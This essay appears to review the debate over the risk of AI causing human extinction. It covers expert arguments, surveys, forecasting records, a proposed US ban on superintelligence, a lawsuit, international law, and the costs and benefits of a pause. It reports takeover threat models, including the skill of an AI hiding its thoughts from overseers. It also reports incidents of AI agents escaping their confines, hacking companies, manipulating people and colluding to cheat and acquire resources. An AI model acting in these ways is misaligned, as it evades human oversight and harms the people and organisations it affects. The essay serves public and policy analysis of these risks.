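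Ball, a science writer, thinks it is a mistake to argue about the numbers at all. He believes the AI industry has trained the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, so journalists hardly question what the engineers say. This is a fair criticism of the coverage, but it gives no reason to think the danger is small, because an industry can frame a debate to its own advantage and still be right about the risk.

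### Irving, Gowers and the argument from mechanism

Geoffrey Irving was until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), he puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says he is "not claiming precision" and that the figure reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He does not expect anyone to settle them in time to change course, and he wants AI development paused now. This is an extreme case of the evidence dilemma, because the conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

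Irving's number depends on how he thinks the disputed questions combine, because open questions do not by themselves make the odds of extinction even. If three things each have an independent 50% chance of going wrong, the chance of extinction is 12.5% when all three are required and 87.5% when any one is enough.

He does describe a mechanism. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of his essay, an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and coordinating with other AI agents. He thinks companies already train their models for very similar skills. The four skills explain how an AI could gain power better than they explain how everyone would die, which is the gap Marcus complains about. But his objection has less force against a permanent loss of human control, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

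The best-known argument from mechanism comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They and their colleagues gave a shorter version in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). It makes four claims about the danger:

- AI will not stop improving at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went from losing to weak professionals to beating the best ones within about a year.
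- A superintelligence is very likely to act in pursuit of goals.
- With current methods, those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
- A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

They conclude that only an aggressive response by governments can avert catastrophe. Their argument requires judgements of probability, though not frequencies. If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, the figure is about 6%. People who disagree moderately about each claim can therefore reach very different probabilities for all four together.

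The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, is less certain than either side. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes how he came to take the question seriously. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, had given up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers had avoided the subject, partly because he feared he would feel obliged to act. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he had argued mainly that AI would need to have desires before it could want to kill anyone.

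Gowers now regards that as a bottom-layer argument, one that comes to mind at once and that specialists answered long ago. Their replies form the next layer, and the replies to those form the one above. He asks sceptics to address the higher layers before dismissing the danger. This is good advice, though the specialists' answers are not necessarily correct.

He also repeats a calculation in favour of Tsimerman's project. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1 is as much a guess as any estimate of extinction, and almost any project could be justified by a similar guess. Munthe illustrated a similar problem with Pascal's wager.

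### Surveys and forecasting records

Surveys show how widely opinions vary, and how much they depend on whom the organisers ask:

| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (a quarter gave more than 1%) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (middle half 0.25% to 12%) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
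| People working on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% (mean 34%) |

The 2023 survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest. They wrote to everyone who had recently published at six leading AI conferences, and 2,778 people replied, about 15%. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similar loss of power, but 10% for this happening because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that few had a settled number in mind.

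People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to reply. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if every researcher who ignored the survey thought the risk was zero, 6% to 8% of all those contacted would still put the chance at 10% or more. The worry is therefore hard to dismiss as a fringe opinion, though it could still be wrong. The 2026 group had chosen to work on existential risk, so its high figures are even less surprising. It was also small, with 59 people agreeing to have their answers published.

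Forecasters' records on AI progress are easier to check. The 2022 tournament asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this by 2025 and AI experts gave 8.6%, and two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters therefore did worse than the experts on the speed of progress, at least, although Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that officials should trust superforecasters' estimates if they trusted anyone's. People who thought the danger was low because they expected slow progress should raise their estimates, but those who expect people to keep control of even very capable AI have less reason to.

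### Incidents and experiments

Many steps in the argument can be tested before any catastrophe. Researchers can measure whether models hide their reasoning, resist being shut down, or speed up the development of better models. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. This supports the claim that AI can speed up its own development, though METR warned that it might have missed important bottlenecks.

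Real incidents are further evidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended confines in May 2026 and hacked other companies in July. It also describes a similar case at Anthropic, in which an agent manipulated people, and groups of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and obtain resources. Security experts interviewed for Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

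Both responses can be reasonable, because people who start with different estimates of the risk can see the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose such incidents are twice as likely if AI is on course to cause extinction as if it is not. Someone who first put the risk of extinction at 10% should raise it to about 18%, and someone who first put it at 0.4% should raise it to about 0.8%. To reach 50%, the second person would need evidence about 250 times as likely if AI is on course to cause extinction as if it is not. The incidents are good evidence that current controls fail, but much weaker evidence that an AI could defeat all of humanity. Testing that directly would be too dangerous, as would infecting animals with mirror bacteria.

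### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced a bill on 3 September 2026, days before Coxon's posts. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, published the bill three weeks later, with support from several employees of leading AI companies. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

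According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently forbid AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The government would have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

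The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake", objecting that it would sacrifice medical advances, scientific discoveries and lower prices. Marcus also opposed the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of the announcement, he accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, even one lasting years, but he thought a permanent ban by one country was too broad and would leave the United States behind.

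Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control those systems. This puts the burden of proof on developers but specifies how they can meet it. The proposal's weakness is that no existing test could provide such assurance. Until somebody devises one, Aguirre's condition would work much like a ban, though it would give companies a strong reason to pay for research into such tests.

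In November Del Schlangen wrote in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors had said that today's models can automate it. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

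The "could lead to" wording is a serious drafting problem because it resembles the broadest reading of the ban on mirror life, which would forbid any research that might contribute to the final step. A narrower rule would be easier to defend and enforce. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, but the original bill uses that term only once and never defines it.

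### The lawsuit and international law

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

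The non-profits may find it easier to get a hearing than Walter Wagner did when he sued over the Large Hadron Collider. California lets private parties bring such cases only if they have lost money or property, but in 2023 its Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can count staff time spent countering a harmful practice as such a loss. A court would still have to decide whether the danger is real enough to make the companies' conduct unfair. The leaders' warnings are good evidence that they knew of a possible danger, but how well the warnings show its size depends on the reasons behind them.

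Some advocates of a ban argue that international law already requires governments to take precautions against AI. States have a duty of due diligence to take reasonable care to prevent serious environmental harm to other countries. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that this duty includes precaution where the evidence is incomplete but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The United Nations Human Rights Committee also interprets the right to life as obliging states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats. These advocates argue that both duties apply to a technology that might kill everyone.

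The argument is plausible as an analogy, but existing law does not go that far. The 2011 opinion concerned seabed mining and described only a "trend" towards making precaution binding on all states. In its 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Due diligence also lets governments choose their measures, so a state could argue that testing and incident reporting are enough. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its members to assess whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, but does not require them to impose one.

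### What a pause would have to achieve

The earlier rule for expected losses can show what a pause would have to achieve. Let *p* be the chance of extinction without a pause, *e* the fraction of that risk the pause removes, *L* the number of people who would die, and *C* the number who die because the pause delays useful technology. Counting only lives, the pause is worthwhile when

*peL* > *C*, or equivalently *e* > *C*/(*pL*).

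Take *L* as 8 billion and suppose the pause lasts five years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI develops slowly, it might soon prevent 2 million of those deaths a year, so the delay would cost 10 million lives. If it develops so fast that it could halve the number of deaths, the delay would cost 150 million. The table gives the smallest share of the risk that the pause would have to remove:

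| Chance of extinction without a pause | Delay costs 10 million lives | Delay costs 150 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 0.38% | 33% | Never worthwhile |
| 3% | 4% | 63% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 3.8% |

The two columns apply to people with different expectations about AI. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% because they expect AI to develop slowly should expect to lose little from a delay, and a pause would have to remove a third of the risk to be justified. Someone who puts it at 10% because they think superintelligence is near should also expect larger benefits from AI, and a pause would have to remove about a fifth of the risk. Their risk estimates differ by a factor of 26, but the shares a pause would have to remove differ much less. Adding economic losses would raise the required share, while counting future generations would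 lower it so far that almost any chance of extinction would justify a pause.

Much therefore depends on *e*, for which the evidence is as poor as for *p*. A pause in one country might remove very little risk if developers elsewhere continued, and could increase it if they were less careful. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, raises the related problem of theft in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal them and the companies could no longer risk slowing down. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

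If developers resumed with the same methods and safeguards after a five-year pause, they would only have delayed the danger. Christiano thinks no single current approach gives better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, so the value of a pause depends on whether researchers could use the time to find a better one.
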